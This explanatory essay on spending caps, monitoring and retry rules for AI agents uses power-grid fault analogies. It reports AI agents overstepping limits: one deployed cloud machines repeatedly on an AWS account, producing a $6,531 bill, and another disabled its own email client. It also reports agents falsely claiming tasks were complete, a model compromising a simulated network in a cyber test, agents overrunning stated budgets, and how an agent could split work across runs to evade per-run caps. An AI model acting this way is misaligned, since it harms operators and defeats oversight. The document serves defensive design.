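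| Purchases by card | Card statement | Card limit | The charge arrives after the use |

An operator can find missing rows by listing everything the agent's passwords and keys let it buy, including things it has never bought, and by comparing past invoices with the meters. If last month's invoices total $3,140 and the meters account for $2,900, the other $240 may belong in a missing row.

Gaps are most likely where two teams' limits meet. Suppose an agent uses a tool that summarises documents, and the tool calls a model with the API key of the team that runs it. The agent's budget records the tool call as free, while the tool's team assumes that each caller has a budget. Counting the cost of the model call in both budgets is like overlapping the protection zones in a power system. Either budget may then trip a little early, but no spending goes uncounted.

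### The DN42 bill

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members experiment with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 an account called JertLinc3522 asked to join. It said it was an AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network, and that it had a deadline because its key for Amazon's cloud would expire the following week. Lan Tian (2026) describes the events first-hand in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

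According to InfoQ, the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. The agent decided that the scan required five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent then deployed the same template repeatedly, creating another copy of everything each time. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

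These amounts come from the operator. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents' tool calls, notes that no public record confirms them. The email that announced the bill also asked for donations, so the operator had a reason to exaggerate. One DN42 member had suspected a scam on the first day. The explanation is more plausible than the exact figure, because repeatedly deploying a template would run up charges in any account that allowed it.

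A rough calculation shows why a token limit could not have caught this. Suppose each machine cost $2 an hour. A set of five would cost $240 a day, so reaching $6,531 in a day would take about 27 sets. Deploying a set takes one model call. If the call reads 50,000 tokens at $3 per million and writes 500 at $15 per million, it costs about 16 cents, and 27 calls cost $4.25. The agent also used tokens for planning and for chatting with DN42's members, but that use did not depend on the number of machines. A $15 cap on tokens might never have tripped. If it had, it would have stopped the agent but left the 27 sets running at $270 an hour.

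This resembles the fault that the far end of the line keeps feeding. The stop has to delete the machines itself, because the agent may already have stopped.

A budget based on the cloud bill would include the relevant spending, but too late. AWS updates its ordinary budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, according to the documentation that Kelly quotes. At $270 an hour, spending would reach $3,240 in a 12-hour gap between updates. Nobody knows whether the operator had set up such a budget, so the incident isn't evidence that one failed.

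AWS's activity log, by contrast, records a machine's launch within minutes. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on launches as well as spending. It also suggests giving each agent its own cloud account, where a permission rule can forbid large machines without affecting anyone else.

AWS checks a rule or quota of this kind before it starts the machine, so there is no meter delay. As Kelly points out, these ceilings don't account for what a particular run has already spent, but a ceiling on the number of machines also limits the spending rate. If an account can run at most ten small machines at 5 cents an hour each, they can't cost more than 50 cents an hour, or $12 a day. Storage and data transfer need their own limits.

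An operator can also reserve the worst-case cost of machines, provided each machine has a fixed lifetime. Five machines at $2 an hour each for at most three hours need a reservation of $30. A run with $100 left could start three such sets, and the program would refuse the fourth. Something outside the agent, such as a scheduled rule in the cloud account, must delete the machines when their time is up.

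Kelly would put the check at a gateway for tool calls, which could refuse a deployment or hold it until a person approves it. In the DN42 case, that would have worked only if the agent had no AWS key of its own. Kelly acknowledges that Waxell's own budget feature counts the cost of model calls but not the cloud bill. For rented machines, the gateway therefore works by restricting what the agent may start, and the operator still needs the quota.

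### Hidden reasoning and other people's keys

A token count can miss usage even in model calls. Many models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers bill for this reasoning as output, but often show the customer only the answer or a short summary.

A gateway that estimates tokens from the text passing through it doesn't count this reasoning. If the visible answer has 500 tokens and the reasoning has 8,000, the gateway records 0.75 cents at $15 per million, while the customer pays 12.75 cents, or 17 times as much. The provider's own usage report includes the reasoning, so the gateway should normally use that. If the report is missing, the gateway can charge the run for the full output cap, which comes to 15 cents for a cap of 10,000 tokens. This works for providers whose cap covers reasoning, as OpenAI's does.

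A subagent can use a different key from its parent. Anthropic's toolkit adds the spending of the subagents it creates to the parent's total, but an agent with command-line access can also start a separate coding tool, which may use the developer's personal key from a configuration file. Suppose the parent starts ten of these tools, and each costs $10.35, like the 50-turn run in the earlier example. The parent's meter might show a dollar or two, while the developer's account is charged $103.50.

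Removing spare keys from the machine prevents this only if the operator finds all of them. A firewall rule that lets the agent's machine reach model providers only through the gateway is more reliable, because it makes any forgotten key on that machine useless.

The firewall doesn't help when somebody takes a key and uses it elsewhere. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers extracted access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in charges in a single day by using Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The agency had built a chatbot on a cheap model and expected a bill of less than $100, but its keys allowed full access to Bedrock, where every model was available by default. No limit inside the chatbot could have stopped the attackers, because none of their calls went through it. The keys needed restrictions, such as permission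 to use only the cheap model.

### Work that continues after the run

An agent can start a process that keeps spending money after the agent's run ends. Suppose an agent writes a script that makes a one-cent search every five seconds, starts it in the background and reports that the task is finished. The script costs $173 a day and uses no tokens.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested agents that could do this. The agents ran around the clock and had their own virtual machines, email accounts and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them and recorded failures that included action loops and uncontrolled resource consumption. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed it had not, so an agent's own report is poor evidence that its background programs have stopped.

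OpenClaw, the software that hosted the agents, could start work without a person in two ways. A "heartbeat" woke the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and a scheduled job ran at a set time. The agent could edit the checklist, so it could give itself more work.

Heartbeats cost money even when the agent has nothing to do. With a 20,000-token prompt at $3 per million tokens, each one costs 6 cents, so 48 a day cost $2.88, or about $86 a month. The larger problem is that a per-run budget may reset with each heartbeat. If each heartbeat counts as a new run with a $15 cap, the agent can spend $720 a day without exceeding it. OpenClaw can also run scheduled jobs in separate sessions, which a counter attached to the main session would miss.

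The experiment is evidence that agents can continue in this way, but weaker evidence that they tend to. Shapira and colleagues found that heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to start, and that the agents rarely used them to pursue a goal unless someone told them to. People initiated most of the agents' actions.

An operator can close most of this gap by running each task on a disposable virtual machine and deleting the machine when the task ends. Anything that has to continue should have an expiry date and draw on the original task's budget.

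### Limits outside the loop

A cap in the wrong part of the program can also miss repeated work inside a run. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for this mistake in 6,549 public Python applications, each built with one of eight agent frameworks. They looked for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit.

A cap on an agent's turns doesn't limit a loop that keeps restarting the agent. In a common arrangement, an agent may take at most ten turns to write a report. A second program evaluates the report and, if it isn't good enough, restarts the agent with its turn count back at zero. If the evaluator rejects 50 reports, the agent can take 500 turns without ever exceeding its cap, because nothing limits the number of restarts. Allowing three attempts in total would hold the agent to 30 turns.

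Hou and colleagues also distinguish a limit from an exit. A program may exit its loop when the model stops calling tools, but this depends on the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the loop ends.

One of their examples comes from NVIDIA's virtual assistant, whose code is public. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. The program doesn't limit the number of attempts, and the history grows with each one. If a developer used this assistant as one step in a workflow limited to 25 steps, the workflow would count only one step no matter how many times the assistant called the model.

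The search tool, IAL-Scan, reads the code without running it, in four stages:

1. It translates each framework's commands into a common form that records loops, model calls, tool calls, growing histories and limits.
2. It connects these into a graph and looks for cycles, including those that a framework creates without a visible loop in the code.
3. It keeps the cycles that can reach an expensive operation or a growing history, and checks whether a limit applies to the whole cycle.
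4. A language model removes likely false alarms.

The first three stages produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. The language model reduced these to 74 findings, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. Sixty-five of the 68 could run up the bill for model calls.

Forty-seven projects are only 0.7 percent of the total, but the rest aren't necessarily safe. When Hou and colleagues checked alarms from two simpler methods, they found seven unbounded loops that IAL-Scan had missed. They also left out loops in which the agent merely makes no progress, because the code alone doesn't reveal them. On the other hand, a confirmed loop isn't a recorded incident, and a dollar cap at the provider, which doesn't appear in a project's code, might stop the loop in practice.

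It is hard to tell whether a limit covers a loop, even with a tool made for the purpose. In all six false alarms, the tool had missed a limit, such as a framework's default of three iterations or a counter outside the loop. The language model's filtering also varied, so three runs over the same projects found 68, 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. A developer who gets a clean result should therefore still test the limit by making the agent fail repeatedly.

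### Faults that draw less than the load

Money is sometimes the wrong thing to measure, even in a table that accounts for all of it. Power engineers have a similar problem when a live wire falls on dry ground or asphalt, which conduct badly, so little current flows. If a 7,200-volt wire meets a resistance of 360 ohms, it draws 20 amperes, on a feeder that might normally carry 400. Engineers call this a high-impedance fault. The wire can electrocute someone or start a fire, but a relay that measures only the amount of current can't detect the fault without also tripping under normal load.

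A harmful agent can be similarly cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for compromising the network was $168, according to the institute's blog post on the tests. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill spent $168 about every 12 seconds.

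The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), so no failed attempts added to the cost. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). An operator could easily mistake spending of roughly $9.40 an hour for ordinary work on a large codebase.

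A real attack might cost more, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, the simulated company had no security staff, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But many kinds of harm need far less work than breaking into a network. An agent that already has write access can delete a database with one command, for a few cents. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that disabled its own email client because it had no tool for deleting a confidential message.

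### What a budget still limits

Budgets can still help prevent harm. A $15 cap would have stopped even the fastest of the institute's attempts before it had spent a third of its total cost. But a $200 cap, which an operator might choose for long programming jobs, would have let at least half of the attempts finish.

A budget also limits how often an agent can repeat the harm. A $5,000 budget pays for about 30 networks of this kind at $168 each. Without a cap, the number depends on how quickly somebody notices.

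Slowing an agent down gives people more time to notice what it is doing. With the $10 token bucket that refills at $2 an hour, the $50 attempt would take at least 20 hours instead of about five. Someone who reviewed the agent's activity every four hours would see the slower attempt four times before it finished, instead of once.

These protections weaken if the agent can divide the work. An agent that saves its progress in a file could spread a $168 task over twelve runs and stay within a $15 cap on each run. A weekly limit on the agent's total spending would catch this if all twelve runs count towards it.

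Spending limits also weaken as models get cheaper. Kelly cites a very rough estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. If that applied to a $168 task, the same task would cost between $17 and $34 a year later. An operator who relies on a cap to limit harm would have to lower it as prices fell, even though agents working properly might need a higher one for longer tasks.

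A budget does almost nothing to stop a harmful action that takes a single call, since even a ten-cent cap leaves an agent enough money to delete a database.

### Monitoring what the agent does

Engineers look for high-impedance faults using signs that don't depend on how much current the fault draws. A fallen wire often arcs, which makes the current irregular in a way that normal load doesn't. Customers' electricity meters beyond the break may also report a loss of power.

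The counterpart for an agent is monitoring its actions. The gateway for tool calls can record which files the agent opens, which machines it contacts and which accounts it uses. An agent assigned to fix a website has no reason to contact the payroll server, whatever the attempt costs.

A decoy gives a particularly clear signal. The operator leaves a fake password where only an agent searching for passwords would find it, and any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, the decoy catches half of these, and one healthy run in 100,000 uses the password by accident. A million runs would then produce about 50 real alarms and 10 false ones. That is a much better ratio than most spending limits can achieve, but the decoy misses the other 50 harmful runs.

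Some harm takes many steps that each look innocent. A person or a second model can read the agent's record and judge whether the steps fit the task. This is slower than checking a number, and the reader can be wrong, so it works best on a selection of runs. Unusual spending is one reasonable way to choose the runs, but some should be picked at random, because harmful runs may be cheap.

None of these methods acts quickly enough when a single command does the damage. The operator has to restrict the agent beforehand, for example by letting it read the database but not delete anything. If its job includes deletion, a person can approve each deletion. People soon start approving everything if requests come every few minutes, so the operator should require approval only for actions that nobody can undo.

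## What should happen after a trip

An agent that reaches its spending cap can wait for a person to decide whether it may continue, just as it can wait for approval of an action. The operator could instead end the run, slow it down, or give the agent a little more money to save its work.

### Stop, pause, slow down or save

Suppose an agent that spends $60 an hour reaches its $15 cap. If it is healthy, it needs another $3 to finish.

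| Response | Loss if the agent is a runaway | Loss if it is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing more | Whatever it hasn't saved of $15 of work |
| Pause for a person | Some staff time | Staff time, and perhaps hours of delay |
| Slow to $2 an hour | $2 an hour until somebody ends the run | The last $3 takes an hour and a half instead of three minutes |
| Allow $1 for saving, then stop | Up to $1 | Up to $1, and the task remains unfinished |

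Stopping an agent outright can waste the money spent on its run. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs with millions of items, such as judging whether products matched a shopper's search. Each agent had 5 million tokens and ten hours, and had to leave its answers in a file before either ran out. The test program cut off 21 of 60 runs at the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the file. The agents could check their remaining tokens at any time, and their instructions warned them about the cut-off. One of the eight runs used Claude Opus 5, whose runs cost about $29 on average.

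Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off. Opus 5's average score for recognising AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on another task more than doubled. But most agents did badly for other reasons. Across all 60 runs, 47 still scored clearly below the same model answering items one at a time, compared with 48 before. The reruns had no token limit, so they don't show that a small allowance would have been enough.

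The cap should include a one-time allowance for saving the agent's work. With a $15 cap, the program could interrupt the agent at $14, tell it to write down what it has, and block every tool except the one that saves files. If the agent's history is 150,000 tokens long and its answer is 4,000, a call costs 51 cents at the prices used earlier, or about 10 cents with caching, so the last dollar pays for at least one call and perhaps nine.

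It is safer still if the agent saves its progress as it works. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that stores the full conversation and logs file changes so that a developer can undo them. If a limit stops such an agent, somebody can read what it did and continue from there. The program should also stop an agent between actions rather than during one, because a half-finished database update can be worse than none.

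Pausing a run works well if somebody is available to approve resuming it. In the earlier calculation, resuming a stopped run with one click cut the cost of a false trip from $50 to $1. But a run that pauses at 2 a.m. may wait until 9 a.m., while any machines it has rented keep costing money. The request for approval should show the money spent, the latest actions and some measure of progress, because a person who sees only "budget reached, continue?" will probably click yes. If nobody answers within a day, the program can save the work and end the run.

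Slowing an agent down can make each call more expensive, because providers keep a cached prompt only for a limited time, often a few minutes. The 400th call in the growing-context example cost 25 cents with caching, so an agent limited to $2 an hour could make one such call every seven and a half minutes. But if the cache lasts five minutes, it expires between calls, so each call costs $2.45 and the agent can make only one every 74 minutes. At that rate the agent has nearly stopped working but is still spending money.

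The reason for the trip is a good guide to the response. If the agent has repeated the same failing call many times, the program can stop it. If the agent has only cost more than expected, the program should let it save its work, then pause it so somebody can look. For a short burst of activity, slowing the agent down is best.

### Reclosing and lockout

Power engineers can also switch the line back on to see whether the fault has cleared. Most faults are brief. For example, a branch or a bird touches a wire and is destroyed by the fault current. Lightning can also start an arc through the air, which usually continues until the power goes off for a moment. Relays therefore often reclose the breaker after about a third of a second, according to Stolp. Somebody has to replace a blown fuse, so even a momentary fault can cause a long outage.

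If the fault is still there when the breaker recloses, the breaker trips again. After a fixed number of attempts it stays open until somebody has dealt with the problem, a state engineers call lockout. NERC's *Incident Review* describes a lightning arrester that failed on 10 July 2024 on a 230,000-volt line in the eastern United States. The controls tried to reclose the breakers three times at each end of the line, and the first attempts at the two ends happened simultaneously. Counting the original fault, the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds before it locked out.

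A few retries are enough because each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is permanent. Suppose 70 percent of an agent's faults are temporary, and a retry clears a temporary fault two times out of three.

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the problem is permanent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 92% |

A fourth retry would work only about 5 percent of the time. Waiting longer between attempts makes success more likely, since three retries within one minute will all fail if the tool is down for ten minutes.

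For an agent, a retry rule should limit total spending as well as the number of attempts, because each attempt can spend money for a long time. Suppose a program restarts a stuck agent with a new $15 whenever it reaches its $15 cap. At $60 an hour, the agent spends $1,440 a day even though the cap stops it every time. A limit of three retries reduces the loss to $60, which is still four times the cap. If all the retries instead share $1.50 set aside from the original $15, the total can't exceed $15.

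Retries need both a maximum number and a shared budget that retrying doesn't renew. The budget alone isn't enough, because if a failed attempt costs five cents, $1.50 pays for 30 of them, and each might send a customer another email.

A recloser usually resets its trip count once the line has stayed on for a while. But an agent's trip count should last for the whole task, because otherwise an agent that completes one small step between trips could go on forever.

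The wallet mentioned earlier, which refilled itself with $1,000 whenever it was empty, breaks both parts of the rule. Its owner, Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, was at dinner when he looked at his phone and saw that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*). Many of his staff have limits and must ask for approval to exceed them, but he had none.

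A thousand dollars did little harm to a company of that size. If the accounting agent had been drawing on the same wallet at $830 a minute, the wallet would have refilled every 72 seconds. Jenkins could have kept most of the convenience of automatic refills by allowing one a month and approving any others himself.

### Bounded Autonomy

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, built and tested a system that limits both the number of retries and the money for them. It is meant for attacks in which somebody plants content in the data an agent reads so that the agent wastes tokens, but the same controls apply to accidents. It works like this:

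1. A program outside the agent's control divides the task into subtasks before the run starts. The agent can't add any.
2. Each subtask gets a token budget once, based on the upper end of what healthy runs needed. Restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew it.
3. Every call goes through a gateway, which reserves the worst-case cost first.
4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the program freezes it. It may then try to resume it with money from a recovery pool, which holds 10 percent of the run's total token budget.
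5. All subtasks share the pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts. Nothing refills the pool, even a successful recovery.

Before each recovery, the program checks whether the interrupted action took effect. If a refund went through, the agent must not issue it again. If the program can't tell whether an action took effect, it doesn't retry it. The agent then gets a new history built from verified facts. The new history matters for ordinary loops too, because an agent that resumes with 50 failed attempts in its prompt may repeat the same attempt.

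Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, banks and phone companies. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but none of these budgets. The attacks in the table are the strongest they tried, and all three used a Qwen model.

| Runs | Change in tokens | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, Qwen | +0.2% | None |
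| Healthy, DeepSeek | −1.4% | +3 points |
| Attack with text that stays in the history | −22.5% | −14 points |
| Attack with oversized tool results | −76.9% | −3 points |
| Attack with false errors | −5.1% | +5 points |

On healthy runs the controls added almost no overhead overall, though token use on the phone-company tasks rose by 9 percent with Qwen and 5 percent with DeepSeek. The small changes in success may be chance, since three points is about four tasks out of 127. The 14-point loss under that attack is more serious. The agent finished 57 percent of its tasks without budgets and 43 percent with them, so some of the tokens saved would have gone to useful work.

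The recovery pool made a large difference. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, these are the success rates with and without it:

| Attack | With recovery | Without recovery | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that stays in the history | 58% | 21% | 39% |
| Oversized tool results | 64% | 23% | 19% |
| False errors | 55% | 31% | 32% |

If the budget had only stopped the agent, most of these tasks would therefore have failed, but a small amount of extra money let the agent finish many of them. The experiment doesn't show that the whole system is necessary, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare the system with a simple cap and three retries. The system also suits only subtasks whose completion a program can check, such as a refund in an order database, so it doesn't suit the market research mentioned earlier.

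### When retries trip something else

The line that failed in July 2024 affected far more than its own customers. During the six short circuits, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts from the grid switched themselves to backup power, although no utility equipment had disconnected them.

Many data centres had controls that count disturbances. Typically, after three in one minute, the data centre moves to its backup supply and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand. NERC (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third disturbance came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. Both sets of controls did what their owners had intended. The utility's retries were reasonable for the line, but the data centres' controls counted each one as another sign of an unreliable grid.

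An agent's retries can shut down a service it shares with other agents. Suppose a payment tool shuts down after three errors in a minute and needs a manual restart. If one agent makes its three permitted retries ten seconds apart and they all fail, the tool shuts down for everyone. If the agent waits more than a minute before each retry, its errors alone won't trigger the shutdown. Retries from several agents can still add up, so the gateway should count them together.

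One trip can also cause others, even without retries. On 22 July 2026, a single fault in Northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect 2,970 megawatts of load, according to PJM, which runs the region's grid. The sudden loss of load raised the voltage, which made a second group disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. The grid's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event PJM has had. The fault had cleared normally, and the chair of PJM's operating committee said the data centres were too sensitive.

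### Restarting everything at once

Restoring power after a long outage can cause an overload. If 1,000 homes each have a 5-kilowatt electric heater that normally runs 30 percent of the time, about 300 heaters are on at any moment, drawing 1,500 kilowatts. After several hours without power on a winter night, every house is cold and all 1,000 heaters start together, drawing 5,000 kilowatts. A breaker that trips at 3,000 kilowatts would open again, although there is no fault. Utilities avoid this by reconnecting one section at a time.

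Reconnection caused no significant trouble after the 2024 event, but NERC warns in its review that it could if large loads return in an uncontrolled way. NERC recommends that operators agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

A daily budget that resets at midnight can cause a similar surge. Suppose 50 agents have been waiting for the reset, each with a history of 150,000 tokens. Their cached prompts have expired, so their first calls cost $22.50 in total instead of $2.25. This could trip a limit on the spending rate even though no agent is running away.

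Those calls also contain 7.5 million new tokens. Under a rate limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, the provider needs 15 minutes to accept them all. It refuses most of the agents at first, and if they all wait the same amount of time before retrying, they exceed the limit again.

The remedy is to stagger the restarts. If one agent starts every 30 seconds, the first calls use 300,000 tokens a minute and leave 200,000 for the agents already working. The last agent starts after about 25 minutes, so urgent tasks should go first. Agents without a common scheduler can each wait a random time instead.

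Only agents that stopped because the *team's* money ran out should restart automatically. An agent that reached its own cap should stay locked out until someone checks it. Otherwise, a stuck agent with a $15 daily cap would restart every midnight and spend $450 a month.

### Telling the agent its budget

Many trips would be unnecessary if agents planned their spending, and the simplest way to encourage this is to tell them how much they have left. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this for agents that search the web in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025). After every tool result, the agent received a short message stating how many searches and page visits it had used and how many it had left. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of very hard questions.

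| Allowance for each tool | Agent sees what is left | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

An agent told its remaining budget did as well with an allowance of 10 as an agent without that message did with 100, and it cost 31 percent less. But when both had an allowance of 10, the message raised the cost by 31 percent because the agent used more of its allowance. Telling an agent that it has plenty of money left may therefore increase spending, so the stated budget should be an amount the operator is willing to spend in full.

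Agents also exceed budgets they can see. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models tasks in a simulated set of phone and web apps. The prompt included the total and remaining budget at every turn. Even so, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts.

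This is probably because models learn mainly from whether they complete a task, so a success that uses twice the budget earns the same reward as one that stays within it. When Lamb and colleagues trained the models further on task success alone, the models still often went over budget. When the researchers instead gave no reward for any attempt that went over budget, the models learned to adapt. For example, they made about 1.9 tool calls per step when they had only ten steps, compared with about 1.5 when they had 32.

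A harsher rule, which punished overspending even if the task succeeded, generally produced the best compliance, but it also made the models fail more tasks that they could have finished within the budget. No method produced perfect compliance in every setting. Larger models may be better at staying within budget, but Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among those that ran out of tokens without producing a result. Sol had noted that it should monitor the budget, but it then started a script that made thousands of calls, and the money ran out soon afterwards.

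Bai and colleagues found that agents underestimate what they will need before they start a task, and agents are also too optimistic partway through. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on four kinds of task. They then replayed each run, asking the model after every turn how much more it would need or whether success had become impossible. On every kind of task, all five models underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and they mostly recognised failure in the last fifth.

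Even a late warning has some value. Stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most but also gave the most false alarms. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the question at every turn.

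An agent's own estimate is therefore more useful for stopping early than for deciding whether to give it more money. If an agent reaches its cap and asks for $3 to finish, the person who approves the request should expect it to need more than that.

Ye and Tan call a budget in the prompt "soft enforcement" because it depends on the agent's cooperation, and they pair it with an outside monitor that halts the agent whether or not it cooperates. An operator can combine the two by telling the agent that it has $14 and setting the gateway to refuse calls at $15. An agent that plans well will then finish or save its work before the gateway refuses any calls, and one that ignores the message still can't spend more than $15.
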